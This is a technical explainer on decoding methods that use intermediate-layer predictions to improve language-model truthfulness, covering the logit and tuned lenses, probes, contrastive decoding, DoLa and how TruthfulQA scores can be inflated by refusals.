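# Decoding-time methods that use knowledge in the intermediate layers of language models

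## How a model's intermediate predictions can be read and used

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding method is the rule that picks a token from those probabilities. Some decoding methods that aim for more truthful answers also use the intermediate layers, where a provisional prediction of the next token can often be read well before the final layer. These methods change only how text is generated, not the model's weights, so they need no retraining.

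*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these methods, assumes that the late layers supply facts which the earlier ones lack. This is nearly the opposite of the finding people often use to explain all of these methods, that the correct answer forms in the middle of the network and the late layers then overwrite it.

### From a prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "The capital of Washington State is", a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then revises the vector at every position, which is called that position's hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers. Many of the models in this literature have 32 layers.

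A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions: it computes a weight for each of them and adds a weighted mixture of what they carry. This is how anything about "Washington" or "capital" can reach the position of "is", where the answer has to come out. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position alone. It runs the vector through a small neural network and adds the result. Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, writes the two steps for models of the LLaMA type as

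$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(u_\ell))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and Norm brings a vector to a standard scale. Both blocks add to the state and neither replaces it. A late layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding a vector that points the other way, so the architecture alone does not settle whether late layers help a correct answer or harm it.

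After the final layer $L$ comes the output head. It normalises the state once more and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one raw score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit $z$ for "Olympia" is 1 higher than the logit for "Seattle", "Olympia" is about 2.7 times as probable.

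Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which favours the most probable tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. This applies to both base models, which have only been trained to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions.

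### Lenses and probes

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output head to a state other than the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens. In the notation of Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, the logits for layer $\ell$ are

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

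which is the model's own final step with $h_\ell$ in place of $h_L$. The result is the prediction the model would output if every remaining layer added nothing. On GPT-2 the readings made sense. Very early layers often gave nonsense or words that merely had the right part of speech, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess appeared, which the later layers refined. Partway through the word "autoregressive", for instance, the early guess for what follows "aut" was "oreceptor", and only later did the reading settle on "oregressive".

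The lens can fail to show information that is present in the model. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The lens would return gibberish for this network, although no information would be missing. The additive structure makes such rotations unlikely but does not rule them out. The same post also gives an example from GPT-2 itself, which read a text that had already used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then reached "when people say" again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. A low reading for "Olympia" at layer 16 is therefore poor evidence that the model has no access to the fact at that point, because attention may still fetch it from another position.

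The lens also works much better on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no plausible predictions through much of GPT-Neo and BLOOM. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Even predictions that look sensible can be systematically biased toward certain tokens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average lens distribution differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits, although one model was roughly 75 times the size of the other.

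Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a small learned correction in front of the output head:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ convert the state at layer $\ell$ into the form the output head takes as input. Belrose and colleagues train a separate matrix and vector for each layer, with the model itself frozen, so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The corrected readings were less biased and predicted text better throughout. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA-13B also transferred well to Vicuna, a chat model built from it.

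The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the true answer, so its training does not reward finding facts that the model would not go on to express. This training can also obscure what the late layers do. If the last layers raise or lower the scores of certain tokens in much the same way on most inputs, the translator can learn that shift and apply it to the earlier state, so the shift no longer appears as a change between layers. A tuned lens may therefore hide real changes, while a logit lens may show changes that are only in the internal format. A reading is more trustworthy when the two lenses agree.

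A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's hidden states using their own labels. For example, one could feed a model many statements such as "Olympia is the capital of Washington State" and "Seattle is the capital of Washington State", record the state at layer 16 each time, and fit a classifier to tell true from false. If it succeeds on new statements, the distinction can be extracted from that layer, and the classifier's weights give a candidate truth direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which true and false statements tend to separate. Belrose and colleagues stress the known danger that a probe may pick up features that play no part in the model's behaviour, so its success does not show that the model uses the distinction when it writes. Finding out requires intervening on the model's states. Belrose and colleagues did this for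 their lens by removing the directions that most affected the lens, and the model's output tended to change disproportionately too.

So a probe trained to detect true statements might work very well on a layer whose lens reading still ranks the wrong answer, "Seattle", first. A decoding rule can compare or combine the lens's next-token probabilities with the final ones, while the direction found by a probe can be used to shift the hidden state.

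### Three hypotheses about the late layers

Chuang and colleagues motivate DoLa with the example of Washington State's capital, for which "Seattle" is a plausible but wrong continuation. Suppose we prompt a 32-layer model for the capital, and a lens gives reliable readings after layers 16, 24 and 32. The percentages below are invented to show what the readings would look like under each hypothesis.

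| Hypothesis | After layer 16 | After layer 24 | After layer 32 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late addition | Olympia 2, Seattle 30 | Olympia 10, Seattle 30 | Olympia 28, Seattle 30 |
| Late suppression | Olympia 30, Seattle 15 | Olympia 45, Seattle 25 | Olympia 20, Seattle 50 |
| Late sharpening, wrong answer ahead | Olympia 20, Seattle 30 | Olympia 20, Seattle 45 | Olympia 12, Seattle 75 |
| Late sharpening, right answer ahead | Olympia 30, Seattle 20 | Olympia 45, Seattle 20 | Olympia 75, Seattle 12 |

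The late addition hypothesis is that late layers raise the correct answer's probability. In the table, they raise it, but not quite enough to make it the top candidate. The late suppression hypothesis is that the correct answer leads at an earlier layer and late layers then lower its probability. The late sharpening hypothesis is that late layers concentrate probability on whichever candidate already leads, right or wrong, much as a lower temperature would.

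Greedy decoding returns "Seattle" in three of the four rows, and the final probabilities alone do not show why, but the remedy depends on the cause. A rule that raises the scores of tokens whose probability has grown since layer 24 recovers "Olympia" under late addition, where its probability nearly tripled while that of "Seattle" did not change. Under late suppression, the same rule picks "Seattle", whose probability doubled. Using the layer-24 prediction instead would fix that case, but not late addition, where "Seattle" was already ahead at that layer. Neither method helps when the late layers only strengthen a wrong prediction, because the error was already present by layer 16.

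The rows also show how easily one could misread a real measurement. Late addition predicts a rise in the correct answer's probability, but sharpening also raises it whenever the correct answer leads. The fall in the probability of "Olympia" from 20 to 12 percent looks like suppression, but "Olympia" never led in that row. Telling the hypotheses apart requires tracking the candidates' order as well as their probabilities, and analyzing the questions a model gets wrong separately from those it gets right.

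Chuang and colleagues argue for late addition, but only for some tokens. In LLaMA-7B, they found that predictions of names and dates kept changing into the last few layers, while predictions of function words and words copied from the question were settled by the middle layers. Halawi and colleagues give the clearest statement of late suppression. They used classification prompts with wrongly labelled worked examples, and accuracy fell after a certain layer as the wrong labels influenced the predictions. Their result doesn't show whether something similar happens with ordinary factual questions. The closest source for late sharpening is *interpreting GPT*, which describes guesses that form in the middle layers and are refined in later ones. These hypotheses are compatible, since different ones could hold for different tokens, prompts or models.

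These methods rest on different premises. DoLa assumes that late layers add knowledge, while methods that restore an earlier layer's prediction assume that late layers suppress it. Other methods need neither assumption. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a false passage leaves unstable representations in the middle third of the network, and it penalises candidate passages for this instability. Methods that push hidden states along a truth direction require only that true and false be separable somewhere in the network. The original form of contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one and relies on no premise about layers. A higher score for one of these methods is therefore no evidence for the premise of another. It may not even be good evidence for the method's own premise, since a change to the decoding rule can raise a benchmark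 score for unrelated reasons.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Most of the reported gains are on *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, to catch errors that a model learns by imitating human text. The questions invite popular falsehoods, as in "What happens if you smash a mirror?", and 437 of them were kept only after a check that GPT-3 did not reliably answer them correctly. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to misconceptions more than breadth of knowledge. Each question has a set of true and a set of false reference answers. There are two formats, and a method can do well in only one of them.

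In the multiple-choice format the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each reference answer as a reply to the question, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and derives three measures from these scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the true answer scores above every false one. In the original version only one true answer, labelled as the best, takes part.
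- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, after scaling all the reference answers to sum to one.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that score above the highest-scoring false answer, averaged over questions.

Suppose a model assigns likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01 to a question's true answers, and 0.02 and 0.01 to its false ones. (Real likelihoods of whole sentences are far smaller, but only the ratios affect the scores.) MC1 is 1, MC2 is 0.05/0.08, or 62.5%, and MC3 is one half. If the likelihood of the best true answer falls to 0.018, MC1 and MC3 both drop to zero, whereas MC2 drops only to 48%, so MC1 is more volatile than MC2.

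One weakness of MC2 is that it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Doubling every log-probability in the first example raises MC2 from 62.5% to 77% without changing any answer's rank. Any method that replaces log-probabilities with scores on another scale can change MC2 in this way. In *CHAIR*, Sun multiplies a trained classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that this does not affect MC1 or MC3. An answer's length also affects its score, because each additional token lowers the sum. On one question in the same paper, a false answer of four tokens scored higher than three true answers of 9 to 13 tokens.

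Papers also define these metrics differently. *TRACESTEER* (2026) describes MC2 and MC3 as above but uses the highest-scoring true answer for MC1. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC3 more strictly, as the share of questions on which every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Under that description, the first example would score zero instead of one half.

TruthfulQA's answer choices may also give the answer away. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The TruthfulQA team replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar form. They found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions and concluded that past results were probably valid. They worried mainly about the now common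 practice of showing a model all the options together, which lets it pick the odd one out. The original MC1 scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

In the generation format, the model writes its own answer and a judge rates whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Lin and colleagues used human ratings and also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict the human truthfulness ratings. Its predictions were 90 to 96% accurate on answers from models it had not seen. Later papers often use a general-purpose language model as the judge.

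Under this definition a refusal counts as truthful, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness and 0% for informativeness. The standard prompt suggests this reply, and Chuang and colleagues counted it in 38.1% of the answers from LLaMA-33B under ordinary decoding. A method can therefore raise the truthfulness score simply by making a model refuse more often, and the score means little without the informativeness score or the refusal rate. Subbalakshmi and colleagues report the refusal rate and also give results for the other answers alone.

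Papers usually merge the truthfulness and informativeness ratings into a combined score, but they compute it differently. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) multiplies the averages, so 80% truthful and 90% informative give 72%. Other papers count the answers that are both truthful and informative. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports that greedy decoding on 100 questions scores 66% for truthful, 69% for informative and 59% for both, while multiplying would give 45.5%. The combined score can also be lower than the product. For LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues report 62.5% truthful, 69.0% informative and 31.7% combined, against a product of 43.1%. These differences are similar in size to the gains reported for the methods, so combined scores are comparable within a paper but seldom between papers.

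Two other benchmarks appear repeatedly. FACTOR gives the model a long passage with four possible continuations, only one of them factually correct, and checks whether the model assigns that one the highest probability. TriviaQA uses general-knowledge questions to test plain factual recall.

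## Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

DoLa took its formula from an older method that compares two separate models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed that method to improve long continuations of a prompt, such as a news article or a story. The usual decoding methods had opposite faults. Greedy decoding tends to repeat the same phrases, while sampling occasionally draws a poor token, after which the text can drift off topic. Li and colleagues observed that small models have the same faults as large ones, only worse. If a small model assigns a continuation the same probability as a large model does, the continuation may therefore reflect a shared fault. A continuation to which the large model assigns a much higher probability is more likely to reflect something that only the large model has learned.

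### The score and the plausibility constraint

Both models read the text so far, and each assigns a probability to every token in a shared vocabulary. The papers call the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur. Contrastive decoding gives token $x$ the score

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{if } p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

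The difference of logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A score of 0 means that both models give the token the same probability, and each additional point multiplies the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's by about 2.7. The condition on the right is the plausibility constraint. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the strong model.

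The following invented figures show why the ratio is not enough by itself.

| Text so far | Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Score | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Washington State is | Olympia | 28% | 4% | 1.95 | keeps it |
| | Seattle | 30% | 40% | −0.29 | keeps it |
| | teapot | 0.0003% | 0.000001% | 5.70 | discards it |
| The capital of Washington State is Olym | pia | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | keeps it |
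| | pus | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.92 | discards it |

On the first prompt, the contrast correctly ranks "Olympia" above "Seattle", but "teapot" scores higher than both. Both models give "teapot" a tiny probability, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. On the second prompt, the next piece of the word is so obvious that both models predict it almost with certainty. Its ratio is therefore close to one, and "pus" overtakes it. The constraint fixes both cases, with a threshold of 3% on the first prompt and 9.9% on the second.

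Li and colleagues give real examples of each. In one context, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the strong model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the weak one, so it scored 10.6, well above any sensible continuation. The second half of "unicorn" had a probability of about 0.99 under both models and scored only 0.0006. Because the threshold rises and falls with the top token's probability, the contrast has the most influence where the strong model spreads probability over several tokens. Where the strong model gives one token nearly all the probability, that token may be the only one to pass the threshold, and the weak model then has no effect.

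The constraint alone can't change greedy decoding, since the most probable token always passes. It does affect sampling on its own, because it removes improbable tokens. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the whole improvement in free-form text from models that take images as well as text to this effect.

The score uses two final-layer probabilities and no intermediate states, so the method's results don't directly show where in a network a correct answer forms or how the late layers affect it.

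### Fluency and coherence

The original experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two OPT models (6.7 and 13 billion) as strong models, and paired each with the smallest model of its family (100 or 125 million) as the weak one. Li and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 words of passages from Wikipedia, Wikinews and fiction, and generated continuations of 256 tokens. They used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel (five in this case), to look for the continuation with the highest total score. They weakened the small model further by showing it only the last token of the prompt, so that the contrast would favour text connected with the rest of the prompt.

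On average, human judges chose text from contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Nucleus sampling is a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. For stories by GPT-2 XL, though, more judges found nucleus sampling more fluent. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated texts resemble human ones, GPT-2 XL scored 0.92 on Wikipedia passages with the full method and 0.01 without the plausibility constraint.

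The contrast discourages repetition, as the scores of existing texts show. On Wikipedia data, the strong model gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human-written text −3.20, so a search for the most probable text would favour repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human-written text.

Li and colleagues expected the method to bring out facts that only the strong model had learned. In their opening example, it favours the correct continuation "1961", even though the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.1. But they measured fluency, coherence and diversity, not factual accuracy. They also reported that the method did not transfer directly to summarisation, because even a small model's most probable summaries are good and penalising them lowered the score.

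### Better reasoning, slightly worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems with definite answers. They kept the constraint and introduced a weight $\beta$ for the penalty, so that the combined logit became

$$z(x) = (1+\beta)\, z_{\text{strong}}(x) - \beta\, z_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the strong model's prediction by a power of the ratio:

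$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{strong}}(x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. As $\beta$ grows, the ratio dominates and the ranking approaches that of the original score. Most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.5$.

The strong models were the base versions of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the weak one was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 43.1% for the 30B model (Chuang and colleagues call the same size 33B) and from 51.0% to 56.8% for the 65B model. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering; when they did not, the contrast gave no consistent improvement. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, the 65B model rose from 84.2% to 87.4%, and to 88.0% at $\beta = 1$. But the 30B model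 lost 3.6 points on CommonsenseQA, and the 65B model did not improve on MATH, a much harder set of problems.

To see what had improved, O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K questions by hand. Arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are small, but a separate test on standalone arithmetic problems also showed no improvement. In a much larger set of answers, contrasting the models reduced copying from the question. The gain therefore probably came from avoiding poor continuations of the text, much as in the original experiments.

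Tests of factual recall matter more for truthfulness. With the same settings, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. O'Brien and Lewis checked a sample of the TriviaQA answers marked wrong and found that about half were right, but their corrected estimates of accuracy still fell, from 85.8% to 83.7%.

They don't identify the cause, but the formula suggests one. Suppose the strong model gives a correct answer 40% and a wrong one 30%, while the weak model gives them 30% and 10%. Both models give the correct answer a higher probability, but the ratio of strong to weak is 1.33 for the correct answer and 3 for the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.5$ the products are 0.46 and 0.52, so the wrong answer scores higher. At $\beta = 0.25$ the correct answer would still be ahead, by 0.43 to 0.39. The contrast rewards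 what the strong model has learned beyond the weak one, so it can penalise a fact that both have learned.

The choice of weak model also made a large difference, as the GSM8K results for LLaMA-65B show:

| Weak prediction | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 51.0 |
| 1.5B model | 56.8 |
| 7B model, about 10% of the way through training | 57.0 |
| 7B model, about 23% of the way through training | 56.8 |
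| 7B model, fully trained | 49.9 |
| The 65B model itself, prompted with wrong worked examples | 52.0 |

Using a fully trained 7B model as the weak model did slight harm, but an early version of the same model helped as much as the much smaller one. The benefit apparently depends on whether the weak model lacks the relevant skill, not on how many parameters it has. A strong model can also provide its own weak prediction, though this gained only one point (last row).

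### Truthfulness scores and refusals

Chuang and colleagues used contrastive decoding as a baseline when they tested DoLa, with LLaMA-7B as the weak model throughout. The table gives their results, in percentages, for ordinary decoding and then for contrastive decoding.

| Measure | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 38.8 → 55.3 | 62.5 → 81.5 | 50.2 → 75.0 |
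| TruthfulQA, informative | 93.6 → 80.2 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 84.5 → 57.9 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 32.4 → 44.4 | 31.7 → 36.7 | 34.8 → 43.4 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 6.7 → 20.3 | 38.1 → 62.7 | 19.1 → 44.6 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 28.3 → 24.4 | 31.7 → 33.0 | 30.8 → 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 16.7 → 9.1 | 33.8 → 28.4 | 51.2 → 44.0 |

The truthfulness scores rise by 16 to 25 points, but refusals count as truthful. For LLaMA-33B, truthfulness rose by 19 points while refusals rose by almost 25. If every refusal was rated truthful, other truthful answers fell from 24.4 to 18.8 per hundred questions, though their share of the questions the model still answered rose from 39% to about 50%. The contrast may have corrected some answers, or the model may only have refused many questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

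The combined score also rose, but it doesn't exclude refusals completely. With the contrast, 62.7% of LLaMA-33B's answers were refusals and 45.0% were informative. Those figures add up to 107.7%, so at least 7.7% of the answers counted as both, although a refusal should score zero for informativeness. The improvement mostly disappears in the multiple-choice format, where the model can't refuse. MC1 fell for two of the three models and rose by 1.3 points for the other.

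Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals occur because the two models differ in how well they follow instructions. If so, the 33B model would be more likely than the 7B model to give the refusal that the prompt suggests. The contrast would then amplify this refusal just as it amplifies a fact that only the larger model has learned, because the score does not distinguish knowledge from other differences between the models.

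The drop on GSM8K seems to contradict the results of O'Brien and Lewis, who were working on the same family of models at the same time. The size of the weak model is part of the explanation, since O'Brien and Lewis also found that a fully trained 7B model did harm. But in their test it lowered the 65B model's accuracy by only about one point, compared with seven in the test by Chuang and colleagues. The strength of the penalty may explain some of the remaining difference. Chuang and colleagues followed Li and colleagues in subtracting the weak model's full log-probability, while O'Brien and Lewis used a milder weight of 0.5. When O'Brien and Lewis raised the weight to 1, the 65B model's accuracy fell to 44.6%, even with the 1.5B weak model. Chuang and colleagues also tried other weak models, with as few as 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest did better than LLaMA-7B, but most scores only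 matched ordinary decoding. Their main table therefore compares DoLa with a version of contrastive decoding that was poorly suited to reasoning.

### Results with later models

All these experiments used base models released between 2019 and 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared fourteen methods on Llama 2 in both its base and its instruction-tuned "chat" versions. The gains on GSM8K depended strongly on the version:

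| Size | Base, greedy | Base, contrastive | Chat, greedy | Chat, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.9 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| 13B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| 70B | 57.4 | 63.9 | 51.9 | 52.2 |

Contrastive decoding was the best of the fourteen methods on the 70B base model, but its gain almost disappeared on the chat version. Shi and colleagues suggest that decoding methods affect chat models less partly because chat models are more confident. They concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, which leaves a decoding method less to choose from. This effect is especially strong for contrastive decoding because few candidates pass the threshold of its plausibility constraint when the model is confident.

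On a test that measures the share of correct claims in longer answers, contrastive decoding raised the 7B chat model's score from 44.7% to 46.1%. Plain beam search, which needs no second model, reached 47.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset separately. With one fixed setting for all datasets, contrastive decoding's average relative performance dropped by 9.4% on the 7B base model and by 3.4% on the chat version.

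The refusal problem may have persisted in instruction-tuned models. In 2026, Sun tested contrastive decoding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 TruthfulQA questions. It gave 93 truthful answers, against 66 for greedy decoding, but informative answers fell from 69 to 61. Answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 59 to 57, which could easily be chance. The gain in truthfulness therefore came from answers that were truthful but uninformative, which rose from 7 to 36. These may not all be refusals.

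Most other work from 2025 and 2026 adapts the method or uses it for another purpose. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies the subtraction only at tokens where the model's confidence is low, and reports consistent gains on competition mathematics. Its evaluation focuses on mathematics, so it provides little evidence about factual answers. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), an August survey of decoding methods, still relies on the 2023 result to support its claim that contrastive decoding improves reasoning. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) concerns faster generation, but it also shows which models researchers now pair, such as Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

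*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) deliberately uses the effect that Chuang and colleagues suspected of causing the refusals. It contrasts an instruction-tuned model with its base version, which separates the ability to follow instructions from the knowledge both share. The resulting text becomes training data for other models.

The weak model remains the main practical difficulty. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) uses several weak models and describes reliance on just one as a weakness of the original method. *LightReasoner* (2025) moves the contrast into training, citing the computation needed to run two models at every step and the need for a large gap in ability between them. O'Brien and Lewis estimated only 3.25% more computation for a 65B model paired with a 1.5B one, but Shi and colleagues measured generation about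 1.4 times slower than greedy decoding with Llama-2-7B. DoLa avoids the second model by taking the weak prediction from an earlier layer of the strong one.

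## Contrasting the final layer with an earlier one

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, takes its strong prediction from the final layer. It gets the weak prediction by passing an earlier layer's state through the model's own output head, as with a logit lens. It chooses that earlier layer separately for each token. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on the four base LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and 32, 40, 60 and 80 layers, respectively.

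### The procedure

For each new token, DoLa goes through these steps:

1. The model processes the text once, as usual, and the program reads a prediction at each candidate layer. The candidates are the even-numbered layers within one "bucket", a block of consecutive layers. The two smaller models have two buckets, each covering half the network. The 33B model has three and the 65B model four, of 20 layers each. Layer 0, in the lowest bucket, is the word embedding, the vector for the latest token before any layer has revised it.
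2. The program measures how much each candidate's prediction differs from the final one and selects the layer $M$ that differs most.
3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. This is the plausibility constraint with $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. It scores each remaining token by $\log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)$, where $q_N$ is the final layer's probability and $q_M$ the selected layer's. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.
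5. When the model writes text, a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average $A = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, one bit, when they have no token in common. Chuang and colleagues chose the layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's because a large change after a layer makes it more likely that later layers added facts missing at that point.

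Tokens that pass the constraint are ranked only by how much their probability grows from the earlier layer to the final one, because the method subtracts the earlier layer's scores at full strength. Li and colleagues did the same with two models, while O'Brien and Lewis used a milder subtraction.

Choosing the bucket requires some labelled data. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues chose the bucket with the best MC3 score on one half of the questions and used it on the other half. The highest bucket scored best at every model size. For FACTOR and GSM8K, the lowest bucket scored best. The researchers reused the GSM8K choice for StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

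DoLa includes a repetition penalty because the method otherwise sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with two models, where the contrast discouraged repetition.

### The observation behind the method

Chuang and colleagues found that predictions of names and dates keep changing into the last layers. Their example is LLaMA-7B's answer that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986. For each token, they compared the final prediction with the predictions at earlier layers. The divergence stayed very high into the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but became very small from the middle layers on for function words and copied phrases.

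A larger check used about 3,250 passages from a dataset in which annotators had marked the names. For each token, Chuang and colleagues recorded which even-numbered layer differed most from the final one:

| Layer that differs most | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embedding) | 36% | 76% |
| 2 to 18 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 to 28 | 34% | 9% |
| 30 | 25% | 13% |

So the late layers change predictions more often when a name comes next. Chuang and colleagues point out that the figures are somewhat noisy because the model was processing existing text. It may have predicted a name where the text had an ordinary word, or the reverse.

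The divergence doesn't measure whether a prediction becomes more accurate. It would also be high if a late layer replaced a correct name with a wrong one. In the example of Washington State's capital, the late change favors the correct answer. "Seattle" keeps a similarly high probability throughout the network, presumably because it fits the sentence, while "Olympia" gains probability as the higher layers contribute factual knowledge. Chuang and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't count how many wrong answers develop this way.

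Chuang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of where models store facts. One found "knowledge neurons" mostly in the topmost layers of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The other edited facts by changing particular feed-forward layers, and they cite it as evidence for the role of the middle layers. Neither finding establishes that the last layers raise correct answers over wrong ones. In August 2026, the survey *Beyond Tokens* still introduced DoLa with these two findings and the premise that later layers hold more of the meaning.

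### Subtracting layers or averaging them

The invented figures below illustrate the difference between late addition and late suppression, using two candidates whose final probabilities are the same in both cases. All other tokens are too improbable to pass the constraint. The last column gives the geometric mean of the two layers' probabilities, which is the square root of their product.

| Case | Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | Geometric mean |
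|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late addition | correct | 0.05 | 0.30 | **6.0** | 0.12 |
| | wrong | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 | **0.42** |
| Late suppression | correct | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | **0.39** |
| | wrong | 0.10 | 0.45 | **4.5** | 0.21 |
| Correct token below the threshold | correct | 0.005 | 0.04 | 8.0 (discarded) | 0.01 |
| | wrong | 0.40 | 0.45 | **1.1** | **0.42** |
| Correct answer settled early | correct | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.0 | **0.61** |
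| | wrong | 0.03 | 0.10 | **3.3** | 0.05 |

In the first two cases, greedy decoding picks the wrong token, which has a probability of 0.45 against 0.30 for the correct one. Under late addition, the correct token's probability has grown sixfold since the earlier layer, while the wrong token's has barely grown. DoLa therefore picks the correct token, which has a probability of 0.84 after the softmax. Under late suppression, DoLa makes the error worse by raising the wrong token's probability to 0.88.

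Taking the geometric mean of the two layers' probabilities averages their logarithms, which favors tokens that both layers support, whereas DoLa subtracts one logarithm from the other. Averaging recovers the correct answer under late suppression but fails under late addition, and no single rule of this kind can correct both.

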